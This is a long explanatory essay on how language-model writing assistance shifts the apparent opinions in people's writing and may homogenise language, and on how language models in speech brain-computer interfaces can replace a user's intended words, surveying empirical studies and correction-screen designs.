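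### What readers think the writer believes

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) avoided the trial's problem with heavy users by giving every writer an AI version. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. A randomly chosen model then wrote a paragraph from the writer's agreement score, bullet points or full text. Writers edited this version until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

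Readers thought the AI versions came from people with more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale), more confidence (7.8 points) and less anger (3.7 points). Across 20 scales, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only an agreement score, and still 4.8 points when it had the writer's full paragraph and an instruction to rewrite it.

These results seem to conflict with the rise in neutral essays, but the tasks were different. Röttger and colleagues' models were given the writer's position, while the heavy users whose chat logs are available asked for ideas or for both sides. A model may cover every position when it has none to defend, but argue without the writer's hesitation when it is given one. This is only a possible explanation, and the choice of topics could also matter.

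Writers left 77% of the AI paragraphs unedited and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better. They may have been right, since a timid or clumsy paragraph can also misrepresent its author. Röttger and colleagues measured distortion against how the writer's own paragraph came across. Many of these writers probably own the AI text by Maslen and Rainey's test.

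However, most writers also said they didn't want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme. The researchers warned a second group of writers that AI tends to do this, but those writers edited no more often. A shift of a few points, averaged over many readers, may be impossible to see in one paragraph. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference either. Using software that predicted readers' impressions to choose among several drafts cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers then preferred the AI version in 49% of cases, down from 59%.

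Editing a message with a language model removes its rudeness more than its content. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) estimates that for each 10% of its words a model changes, a message loses about 10 percentage points of its original hostility, but less than one point of its topic or overall sentiment. That hardly matters in a question about a delivery, but hostility is a large part of the message when someone wants a landlord to know they are furious.

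### Why correcting grammar can change an argument

After learning to predict text, chatbots usually go through preference training, in which developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people rated highly. Raters can tell whether an edited draft reads well, but they usually can't ask its author what it was supposed to mean. An edit that improves the prose but slightly changes the argument could therefore get a high rating.

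Raters also seem to favour familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated as equally correct. The answer that a model without preference training found more predictable tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. The researchers call this typicality bias, and they derive its effect on the trained model. The probability of a text after training is proportional to

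**P(text)^γ × e^(quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β**

P(text) is the probability before preference training, α is the strength of the typicality bias, and β sets how closely training keeps the model to its earlier predictions. γ is 1 when there is no bias. Any bias towards typical text raises it, which has the same effect as a language-model weight above 1 in a decoder.

Suppose "good", "tired" and "wistful" are equally good ways to continue "I am feeling", with initial probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If γ is 2, the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at about 0.6, so γ would be 2 if β were also 0.6, and higher if β were smaller.

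A model editing a draft is much more likely to produce the writer's own wording than it would be without the draft. But when two versions of a sentence are acceptable, it tends to produce the more usual one. Articles about new technology often end by recommending careful regulation, which may be why a model's edit added a call for more testing to a draft that flatly rejected self-driving cars.

This explanation fits the move towards conventional wording better than it fits some of the changes of opinion. Familiar text isn't always balanced, as the more extreme political paragraphs show. Typical wording may also be easier to read, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for clarity.

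The same training could cause this in other ways. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows mathematically that a common training method can exaggerate majority preferences even when it has a perfect record of what people want. A 70 to 30 preference among people might become 90 to 10 in the model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that software used in place of human raters often misjudges vague or jargon-heavy answers. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that answers stayed varied after training on examples and became more alike during preference training.

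Those studies examined answers to questions, so they support the explanation for edits only indirectly. A better test would be to ask two versions of one model, one from before preference training and one from after, to correct the grammar in the same drafts, and then count the claims each version altered.

### Comparing the edit with the draft

It makes sense for a decoder to favour usual wording because its signal is noisy. In the "sculler" example, most speakers who produced that signal meant "scholar". But a writer who types "sculler" almost certainly means it, so there is much less reason for an editing model to change the word. The main exceptions are slips such as "form" for "from", which a grammar check is supposed to catch.

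Unlike Harrell, the writer also has an exact draft to check the result against. Software can highlight every difference, but a long list is hard to check. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) reports that models often scatter edits through a text and noticeably change its meaning, while human editors tend to keep related changes together.

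Language models aren't reliable at checking whether meaning has changed either. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed one detail in each passage, such as how certain or frequent something was, and asked four models whether the meaning had survived. The models wrongly approved the passage 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the surrounding prose had changed too. A short checklist reduced these errors by 24 to 76 points. Liao and colleagues also used a model to judge the claims, so their figures warrant some caution.

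Kaliutau didn't test human readers, but a writer must similarly find one important change among dozens of harmless ones. Writers at least know which sentences they care about most, so they can compare those with the draft first. The students who wrote about self-driving cars could have found both altered conclusions by rereading their last paragraphs.

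## Is writing becoming more alike, and would that be wrong?

Detecting homogenisation requires comparing texts by many people, because a writer who rereads an edited essay can't tell whether everyone else's essays are starting to reach the same conclusion.

Suppose four pupils write about their grandmothers for a school magazine. One opens with her grandmother's hands, one with her temper, one with the smell of her kitchen and one with the bus she always missed. A teacher marks the openings 5, 6, 4 and 6 out of 10. The pupils then ask a chatbot for help, and it suggests opening with the grandmother's hands. Three of them do so, the fourth keeps the bus but tidies the sentence, and the teacher gives all four new openings a 7. Each opening has improved, but someone who reads the whole magazine now finds three that start the same way, when all four used to differ.

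Writing can also change without becoming more alike. Suppose one writer uses "crucial" once in 10,000 words and another uses it five times. If a chatbot's influence leads each of them to use it two more times, the word becomes more common, but the difference between them is still four uses. Counting the words a chatbot uses often can therefore show that it has influenced people's writing, but not that their writing has become more similar.

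### Better stories that resemble each other

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Padmakumar and He compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with GPT-3, and with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 given preference training. Only the essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written alone, which fits the idea that preference training favours typical text.

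In Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), 293 people wrote very short stories, and some of them could ask a language model for ideas first. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more alike.

In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with newer models. They analysed essays by 247 people, who each spent about five minutes on an argumentative piece and five on a creative one. Essays written with one chatbot scored about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than essays written alone, but their ideas were slightly more alike (a similarity of 0.748, against 0.735). The researchers randomly gave each person in the one-chatbot group either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, so splitting people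 between two companies' models didn't prevent the effect.

The difference in similarity is small, and the researchers excluded about 41% of the people they recruited. GPT-5.2 also scored the essays, including those it had helped with, although its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample. People in a third group, who used two chatbots with different roles, had ideas about as varied as those of people writing alone. But in the direct comparison, the difference between using one chatbot and using two was just short of statistically significant.

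### Do different models give the same answers?

People who use different models might still write alike, because different models can give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each. The average similarity between two different models' answers, measured using embeddings, ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two models from the same company both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

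These percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the original study's main similarity threshold. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format explain only part of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also object that nobody had collected human answers to the same requests.

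Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time fell into two main groups, which described time as a river or a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers used a river. A sculptor (18.4%) and a pickpocket (16.4%) were both more common than a weaver (13.6%), and a few answers used rarer metaphors, such as a glacier. (The figures add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.) Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They are right that the original description was inaccurate and the example unrepresentative, but the answers about time were still very similar, since four in five used the same metaphor.

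Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to many models. The models' answers were much more similar to each other than the people's were, even after Wenger and Kenett accounted for differences in how the answers were structured. The comparison with people makes this better evidence than a high similarity score alone.

But people choose what to ask for, reject some answers and edit others, so similar answers from models don't necessarily lead to similar finished texts. To find out whether they do, we need to look at what people publish.

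### What has happened to published writing?

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review research from several fields and conclude that language models risk narrowing people's language, perspectives and ways of reasoning. They also argue that people converge towards a norm that favours some groups. The training text overrepresents English speakers, richer countries and better-off people, so writers from other groups would have to change more.

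The largest direct test of whether writing is becoming more alike is *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* by Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Part of the study tracks about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 computer science abstracts month by month. The researchers scored each text for writing complexity and measured how widely the scores varied. The variation declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release.

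It isn't clear how much of that decline AI caused. Variation among the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT, but fell nearly three times as fast afterward. Among the news articles, variation dropped sharply when ChatGPT came out, but changes in the amount of AI-written text didn't predict later changes in variation. On Reddit, they did, but the statistical test covered the previous 20 months, and the data continue for only 24 months after the release.

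Sourati and colleagues also had three older models, including GPT-3.5, rewrite texts from before ChatGPT, so the rewriting clearly caused any changes. It usually reduced the variation in complexity, and the significant reductions ranged from 21 to 50%. There were exceptions, such as Llama 3's grammar corrections, which made the abstracts more varied. This is fairly strong evidence that rewriting reduces variation in this one feature of style, but two equally complex texts can still be very different.

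*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, and found no lasting convergence. Words became longer and the papers became harder to read. Given one paper from before 2024 and one from after, software could pick the later one about 86% of the time, using words such as "of" and "across". But vocabulary became more varied, and the researchers present this as evidence against homogenisation.

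That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because measures of varied vocabulary mostly track how seldom a paper repeats its own words. If a model gave every author the same wide range of synonyms, the papers would become more alike even though each one used a more varied vocabulary. Van Nuenen's rewritten stories also gained a more varied vocabulary while all shifting in the same direction.

Kosch and colleagues' best test measures the share of four-word phrases that appear in at least two papers. That share was 0.37 to 0.41% between 2009 and 2020, rose to 0.42 to 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began before ChatGPT existed and ended when AI use was probably at its highest. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that writing is steadily becoming more alike, at least in the one field studied.

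### Words that spread and words that people drop

Models affect vocabulary in many languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) compared a model's continuations of up to 100,000 half-sentences from news articles in each language with the real endings. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and in 16 of the human ones. The model also overused verbs with a similar meaning in 24 of the 34 languages. From 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, the words the model overused most became more common in news in 26 languages and less common in eight. Across all 34, their use rose by an average of 15.1%, while the use of comparison words fell by 4.5%.

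Some of the articles may contain text that a chatbot wrote. Unscripted speech avoids most of this problem, since people rarely consult a chatbot while speaking. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words from conversational science and technology podcasts, half from before 2022 and half from after. The use of words associated with AI rose by about 23% on their weighted average, while the use of synonyms barely changed.

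However, only 20 of the 34 target words occurred at all, and "crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common. "Align" became more common, but that may be because technology podcasts had also begun to discuss AI alignment. The paper describes the overall effect as moderate, which seems right.

People can also reverse such a change. According to *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), "delve" became more common in podcasts after ChatGPT's release, then fell back around the time that people began to recognise it as a chatbot's word. In the CHI papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 by 2026. "Underscore" kept rising, from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. Writers seem to drop such words only after learning to be embarrassed by them.

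### When a similarity score measures length

Many studies of homogenisation report the average similarity between embeddings, which text length can strongly affect. Liu and Shu found this when they re-examined one of Liu's own results, in which conservatives' comments on a political forum seemed to have become more alike after late 2022. They cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths, and keeping 150 words of each instead of 10 raised the similarity by eight times the change Liu had originally reported. When they replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the original effect remained.

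They then assessed 31 studies that use such scores. Of the 12 that compare different periods, they rated 6 at medium or higher risk, since people may start writing longer or shorter texts for many reasons. Of the 19 that compare groups at one time, only 4 were at risk, including a comparison of admissions essays by people and by models, and a study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which essay length differed between groups. A result rated at risk isn't necessarily wrong, but its authors would need to check it.

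Liu and Shu checked Doshi and Hauser's result by measuring the stories again with three kinds of embedding software. The stories written with an AI idea were still more alike than those written without one under all three. The table shows how much the problem affects the main results described here.

| Result | What the researchers measured | Does text length weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser's stories | Embedding similarity | Little, as the effect survived a re-test |
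| Kumar and colleagues' essays | Embedding similarity of short summaries of each idea | Probably little |
| Jiang and colleagues' model answers | Embedding similarity | Probably little, but there was no human comparison |
| Sourati and colleagues' texts | Variation in writing complexity | Not through embeddings |
| Kosch and colleagues' papers | Shared phrases in extracts of equal length | No |
| Juzek's news and Anderson and colleagues' podcasts | Frequency of particular words | No, but this doesn't measure similarity |

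So the criticism weakens some claims about whole websites becoming more uniform since 2022. It does much less damage to the randomised experiments.

### Are ideas converging, or only their wording?

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) argues that researchers often mistake similar wording for similar thinking. Burtch studied computer code, where the two are easier to separate, using 61,565 entries to online programming contests. Many programs need a "seed", an arbitrary number that lets other people reproduce their random steps. Programmers have long liked to use 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among entries that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% by May 2026.

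The entries also became more alike in details such as the names of variables, but Burtch found no significant convergence in how contestants solved the problems. On one of the two measures, the estimate is too uncertain to rule out that approaches converged as much as wording did. On the other measure, the two trends clearly differ. Contestants also have an unusually strong reason to try something different, because they want to win.

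Burtch suggests that people's choices stay varied when they make them themselves but become more alike when they leave them to the model. A programmer who asks for a particular method gets that method, but accepts whatever seed the model supplies. This could explain much of the evidence on prose. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish an argument leaves the wording to the chatbot. The people in Doshi and Hauser's experiment left part of the story to the model, and their stories became more alike.

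Even writers who only ask a model to revise their work may delegate more than they intend. Abdulhai and colleagues plotted the embeddings of student essays before and after revision. The students' own revisions moved the essays in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. An embedding mixes style with meaning, so this doesn't prove the arguments converged, but the edited conclusions about self-driving cars show that some could have.

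### Mill on custom

In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill defends individuality against custom. Mill accepts that customs record what earlier people learned, and thinks it would be absurd to ignore them. But those people may have had too narrow an experience, or misunderstood it. A custom can also be good in general but not suit a particular person. Even when it does suit them, following it automatically does not develop their ability to think: "He who does anything because it is the custom, makes no choice." Mill compares our mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use.

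A language model's suggestion is a kind of custom, since it reflects what many people have written in similar contexts. Two people might write identical letters of condolence that include "I'm sorry for your loss". On Mill's view, the one who considered the phrase and decided that nothing else would be kinder made a choice, while the one who tapped it because it appeared on the screen did not. Mill's concern therefore differs from Maslen and Rainey's test of ownership. The second writer may own the sentence, because they would endorse it if asked, and still have used no judgement in writing it.

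Mill was writing about how people should live, though, and deciding how to open an email does little to form most people's characters. Someone who saves an hour on routine messages could use it for a decision that exercises their judgement much more. Mill also worried about a society that punished eccentric people with its disapproval. A phone keyboard doesn't apply that pressure itself, but readers could, if they get used to polished messages and begin to think that unpolished ones look careless.

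### Orwell on ready-made phrases

George Orwell's essay *Politics and the English Language* (1946) makes a different argument, about how ready-made phrases affect thinking. They are tempting because they take no effort to find and sound roughly right. But Orwell warns that they will "even think your thoughts for you, to a certain extent", and can partly hide a writer's meaning from the writer. He recommends putting off using words for as long as possible, getting the meaning clear, and only then choosing the phrase that fits it.

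Predictive text reverses that order by offering the phrase first. The writer in Bhat and colleagues' study who stopped thinking and started reading the suggestion had the problem Orwell describes. The effect is probably worst for people with only a hazy idea of what they want to say, because they have little to compare the phrase with.

Orwell objected to people accepting words before they know what they want to say. They can do this with or without software, and people wrote all of his bad examples, so we can't blame machines for the habit. He also wanted plain, concrete English, which is itself a shared convention. A model that flagged stale phrases and prompted writers to explain what they meant would serve his purpose rather well.

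### How a machine's phrase becomes a norm

Mill and Orwell mainly explain what an individual loses. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, ask how a model's wording could change a whole community's language. On their account, a model produces a phrase, people choose to use it, others repeat it, and an institution may then keep it. At every stage the authority comes from people rather than the machine, and the cycle can continue without anyone retraining a model.

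A hospital might adopt a chatbot's apology as its standard reply to complaints. If other hospitals copied it and patients came to expect it, a manager who wrote a more personal apology would have to explain why it departed from the template.

Liapis and Panagopoulos think this could weaken our ability to judge what we read. Someone who sees the same claim in similar words from five sources may take it for five independent opinions, when all five writers got it from one model. They also fear that the shared words and concepts people use to understand their experience will narrow. Activists coined one such term, "sexual harassment", in the 1970s for something many women had experienced but had no accepted name for. At the time, a model that defaulted to common wording might have changed it to "unwelcome attention", which sounds less serious.

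This framework is philosophical, and the existing experiments aren't offered as proof of it. New terms also spread because people insist on them, and a chatbot can spread a new term quickly once enough people have written about it. The risk is greatest while only a few people use the term.

### What shared conventions are good for

In 1490 William Caxton, England's first printer, told a story about a merchant who asked a woman for "egges". She replied that she spoke no French, and another man had to explain that the merchant wanted "eyren", her word for eggs. Printing helped to standardise written English, and Anderson and colleagues list it with the telephone among technologies that have changed how people use language. English lost the word "eyren", but hardly anyone now has difficulty because of it.

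Conventions save readers work. A pharmacist can read a prescription more easily when it is written in the standard way, and a scientist can find the sample size faster when it is in the usual place. Even in personal writing, a familiar phrase can be the considerate choice, since a grieving reader may not want to work out an unusual one.

Convention also matters a great deal to people writing in a second language. A Brazilian chemist with a sound result may lose a reviewer's goodwill through awkward English, which a model can fix in a minute. It would be unfair to ask the chemist to keep the awkward sentences so that English prose stays varied, especially if those asking are native speakers. The Indian participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study had a different problem, because the suggestions changed what they described as well as how well they wrote.

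The help may also raise the standard. Kosch and colleagues warn that newcomers and second-language writers are hurt most when reviewers' idea of normal academic prose shifts. If everyone's English is polished, the chemist needs the model just to keep up, though that is still better than being the only one without it.

The comparison with printing is also limited, because printing mainly standardised spelling and grammar, and did so over a long period. It didn't suggest what to say next in a private letter. A few companies' models can now make such suggestions to hundreds of millions of people at once, and this difference matters more given the evidence that those models give similar answers.

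### What writers, readers and public debate could lose

A writer can lose practice in choosing words and also become harder to recognise. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) proposes measuring the second effect by training software to identify authors from their original writing, then recording how far its accuracy falls once an assistant has rewritten their messages. Whether being harder to recognise is a loss depends on the writer. A novelist would probably hate it, while someone reporting a crime at work might be grateful.

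When a model rewrites a text, readers can lose clues about who wrote it. In Sourati and colleagues' experiments, software that guessed writers' traits, such as age group and political party, scored about six points lower (out of 100) after a model had rewritten the texts. It also tended to guess that the writers were older, and it labelled some Republicans as Democrats. Part of the decline may have occurred only because the software was trained on unedited texts. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the rewriting weakened the link between words about friends and a writer's concern for loyalty, but not the link between negative words and neuroticism.

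An employer who can no longer guess an applicant's age has lost nothing they were entitled to. But if a friend's messages sound cheerful while the friend is becoming depressed, the people who might have helped no longer notice.

For public debate, varied ideas matter more than varied wording. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite research suggesting that groups investigate a question better when their members try different approaches and don't agree too early. Suppose a thousand people answer a government consultation on a new road, and a chatbot suggests the same three objections to most of them. Even if every respondent sincerely endorses what they sent, officials would hear less about the flooded underpass that only people on one street know about. They also couldn't tell how many respondents had thought of the three objections themselves. This may be the most serious loss, but we have better evidence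 that wording is converging than that ideas are.

### Sensible choices that add up badly

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, use mathematics to study how individual decisions could produce uniform language. In one version of their model, each writer has a preferred style and gradually settles at

**(1 − c) × preferred style + c × the model's style**

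where c, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the writer conforms. Suppose Ann likes to use contractions in 10% of the places where she could, Ben likes to use them in 50%, and the language model uses them in 20%. With c = 0.5, Ann settles at 15% and Ben at 35%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20. With c = 1, it disappears.

Now suppose the developers keep retraining the language model on what Ann and Ben write, giving both equal weight. The model's rate moves to 30%, Ann settles at 20% and Ben at 40%. The gap between them is still 20 points, so retraining has changed which style they converge towards but not how close they end up. The researchers also show that personal models can preserve lasting differences between writers.

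When writers can choose how far to conform, each gains clarity and approval by conforming but doesn't count what their distinctive style was worth to everyone else, so the group may conform more than is good for it. Suppose each of ten newspaper columnists can use the same assistant in the same way. Each one who does saves effort worth 2 points but makes the opinion pages duller, which takes half a point from each of the other nine. Every columnist is better off using it, whatever the others do, but if all ten use it, each gains 2 points and loses 4.5.

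The conclusion depends on those values, which nobody has measured, and the researchers tested their model only on simulated writers. They also treat clarity as a benefit to the writer, although readers benefit too. That benefit would probably outweigh any loss of variety in safety instructions, but it might not in opinion columns or replies to a consultation.

Even if the loss of variety outweighs the benefit, it is hard to blame a columnist for accepting a tidy sentence or a tired person for accepting a stock greeting. Refusing would inconvenience them and barely change how alike writing is overall. The companies that choose the default suggestions are in a different position, because one decision affects every writer who leaves the settings alone.

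## Which designs leave the choice of words to the speaker, and at what cost?

Developers also decide how much effort a speaker needs to reject a probable sentence and say something else. The longest record of such decisions comes from Casey Harrell, who spent 22 months working with Peracha and colleagues on the screen he uses to operate his implant. In the earliest designs, he had to repeat the whole sentence if the decoder got any word wrong, which proved impractical.

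### How Harrell's correction screen changed

On day 227 after the implant, the developers let Harrell choose among the five most likely sentences. This helped only if the sentence he meant was one of the five. From day 462 he could replace single words. Over the next few months, the developers added buttons to refresh the suggestions and to insert or delete a word, and then a full on-screen keyboard. The table's last column divides the average time per attempt by the share of attempts that produced a perfect sentence.

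| Correction screen | Time per attempt | Fully correct afterwards | Time per perfect sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences only | 19 seconds | 40% | 48 seconds |
| Sentences and words on separate screens | 34 seconds | 41% | 83 seconds |
| Both on one screen, with inserting, deleting, refreshing and typing | 62 seconds | 59% | 105 seconds |

Harrell found the second design highly effective, although it took nearly twice as long as the first and produced hardly any more perfect sentences. His view may differ from the table because the table counts only perfect sentences, and he says in Card and colleagues' supplement that he can almost always fix a word or two. He estimates that he gets a sentence completely right in 30 to 40% of attempts. That is well below the 59% in the logs for the final design but close to the figures for the first two, so he may have been thinking of the whole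 period. The designs also followed one another while the decoder was changing, so the table isn't a controlled comparison.

He made 91.2% of his successful corrections word by word. These took 46 seconds on average, compared with 18 for choosing a whole sentence, though the sentences he corrected word by word were also twice as long. Typing the replacement worked best, with 76% of sentences fully correct afterward, compared with 65% when he added words, deleted them or refreshed the suggestions.

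One reason may be that the suggested words come from ModernBERT, a language model that predicts a missing word from the words around it. For "my brother was a ...", such a model would probably offer "teacher" and "doctor" long before "sculler". The developers say the suggestions fit the context but don't mention ranking them by sound. Ranking them that way could save Harrell some typing, if the software doesn't already do it.

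Correcting sentences word by word slows him from his usual 56 words a minute to about 17. The sentences he corrected this way averaged 18 words, which take about 19 seconds to say, and correction added 46 seconds. (The *Peer Review File* gives a shorter average of 10.5 words for corrected sentences, which would lower his speed to about 11 words a minute.) Either speed is still better than the 6 words a minute he managed with his head mouse.

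He switches sentence rating off three or four times a week, either because his chair is too far from the eye tracker or because he needs to talk very quickly in an emergency. The correction screen opens from the rating screen, so he probably can't make corrections then either. This means he checks his words least in emergencies, when a wrong one could matter most, though a rough sentence right away is usually better in an emergency than a perfect one a minute later. He estimates that switching rating off affects less than 1% of his sentences.

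Two other features limit what the system displays or keeps. An optional filter removes swear words, which may suit a man with a young child at home, and a privacy mode stops the system from saving anything. Weinberg avoided gossip and dark jokes while he was logging his messages, and a privacy mode could make this self-censorship unnecessary. However, the decoder can't learn from anything said in that mode.

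### Turning down the language model

A developer could give the speaker a slider for the language-model weight. Someone telling a story about rowing might lower it so that "sculler" isn't replaced with a likelier word, then raise it again for small talk. A lower weight also increases the number of ordinary errors. The published feature list for Harrell's system includes no such control.

The best setting is also hard to find. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, changed only the weight. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of people listening to speech. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The software had to pick out what each person was hearing from 1,464 short audio segments.

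When the language model had the true preceding words, a weight of 0.5 raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points, and a weight of 1 raised it by 9.2. When the model had only the decoder's own guesses at those words, which is closer to real use, a weight of 0.15 raised accuracy by 1.25 points and a weight of 0.5 lowered it by 0.7. A weight of 0.5 can therefore help a lot or do slight harm, depending on whether the earlier words were right. A speaker in the middle of a conversation can't be expected to keep adjusting the weight to match.

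It would probably be easier to keep the most accurate weight for the main sentence and reserve one of the five alternatives for the sentence that a low weight would select. This needs little extra computation because the decoder already has the scores. The speaker could then choose "sculler" with one selection. In the example of the two evening messages, "I'm in pain" would be on the list whenever the signal pointed to it. The speaker would lose one of the usual alternatives and would still have to look at the list.

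### Showing confidence and declining to guess

A screen could show doubtful words in grey so that the speaker knew which ones to check. This helps only if the decoder is less confident when it is wrong. According to *Probabilistic Co-Control in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Huang, Narasimha and colleagues, 2026), networks trained with the usual "blank" method stay highly confident even when they are wrong. Harrell's phoneme networks use that method. The method has to work out the timing of each sound by itself, and overconfident outputs help it do so. When the researchers separated the timing from the identification of sounds, the network's confidence became more reliable and its accuracy didn't suffer, so this remedy has no downside for the speaker.

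The language model can also make a confidence display misleading. Suppose a speaker means "sculler" and the signal favours it by 3 to 1, but the language model favours "scholar" by 100 to 1. The decoder shows "scholar" at combined odds of about 33 to 1, so the confidence display would mark the wrong word as safe. Those odds may be right on average, but the display would fail the same few speakers as the decoder does.

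In one of Zhang and Liu's examples, adding context moved the right answer from 40th place to 7th. It also raised the odds of the leading wrong answer over its nearest rival, also wrong, from about even to 34 to 1. They recommend keeping the signal's score and the context's score separate, because a combined score hides whether the decoder's confidence comes from the signal or the context.

The separate scores allowed the decoder to decline to answer. When it could give one answer or none, it answered 58.3% of the time and was right in 90.5% of those cases. In 100 attempts, that is about 53 right answers, 5 or 6 wrong ones and 42 blanks. A decoder that always answered would have been right about 59 times and wrong 41, so declining lost about 6 right answers and avoided about 36 wrong ones.

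The decoder responded 74.5% of the time when it could offer a short list, compared with 56.7% when it judged its confidence only from the gap between the top two combined scores. In both cases the right answer was on 92% of the lists. These figures come from old recordings of listeners, so an implant's would be different. Kim, Ko and Lee (2025), in *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG*, also let a decoder of spoken commands abstain, with a setting that trades accuracy against how often it answers.

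The evening messages show why a blank can be valuable. Suppose the decoder displays a message only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. When the signal points to "I'm comfortable", that message is 90% likely to be right and appears on the screen. When the signal points to "I'm in pain", "I'm comfortable" is still the likelier message, but only at 63%, so the screen stays blank. Of the 20 evenings when the person is in pain, 14 now produce a blank and 6 a false "I'm comfortable". Without the threshold, all 20 would produce the false message. The drawback is that the person has to answer again on 24 evenings when they are comfortable.

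The system will tend to leave blanks for unusual messages, so people who say unusual things will have to repeat themselves more. The screen should also mark each blank, perhaps with the word "unclear", because people can mistake silence for agreement.

### Stopping the device and marking its words

To stop the device, a speaker needs a control that works faster than the words come out. Harrell selects a button by looking at it for half a second to a second, but his words reach the screen about a quarter of a second after he attempts them. He can stop the synthetic voice from reading a sentence aloud, but he can't keep a visitor from seeing it. People in the room can also see his rating, so he can choose "Incorrect" to disavow a sentence quickly, as Rainey thinks users need to be able to do.

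Since day 484 he has been able to switch speech detection off completely, which would prevent sentences from appearing while he sleeps, but he then has to switch it back on before he can speak. The developers later added an animation that moves whenever the decoder detects speech, so he can see if it responds when he isn't trying to talk.

A display could also underline the words that came from the language model. To find them, the software could decode each sentence a second time from the signal alone and see which words differed. The speaker would see "scholar" underlined and know to check it. But in Moses and colleagues' study, decoding from the signal alone got most words wrong, so nearly everything would be underlined. Most of the underlined words would also be right, because the language model usually corrects errors in decoding the signal. It would probably be better to underline only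 words where the signal pointed clearly to a different word.

Only the speaker should see the marks, unless they choose to show them to others. AssistiveWare worries that listeners will unfairly discount AAC users' words, and that worry would apply even more to a sentence with half its words underlined.

### A voice without a language model

The most direct way to stop a language model from replacing someone's words is to leave the model out. *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (Wairagkar, Card and colleagues, 2025) describes software for Harrell's implant that works without one. Every hundredth of a second, the software estimates the sound he is trying to make and plays it in a synthetic copy of his earlier voice. It never identifies words or phonemes.

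A decoder that doesn't choose from a fixed vocabulary doesn't rule out any word in advance. Scientific American's *Brain Implant Lets Man with ALS Speak and Sing* reports that one such system produced made-up words and interjections such as "aah" and "hmm". It also conveyed whether the man was asking a question and which word he was stressing, and it let him hum notes at three pitches. A decoder that produces only text loses intonation and stress, so it can get both words of "You're leaving" right without showing whether he meant them as a question, an accusation or an expression of relief.

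Designs that leave the choice of words to the speaker produce speech that is harder to understand. UC Davis' *First-of-its-kind technology helps man with ALS 'speak' in real time* reports that listeners understood almost 60% of the words, compared with 4% of the man's unaided speech. He et al. give a median word error rate of 43.75% for listeners who wrote down what they heard. Listeners who only had to choose which of six sentences the man had said were right 94% of the time. Harrell's text decoder is far more accurate.

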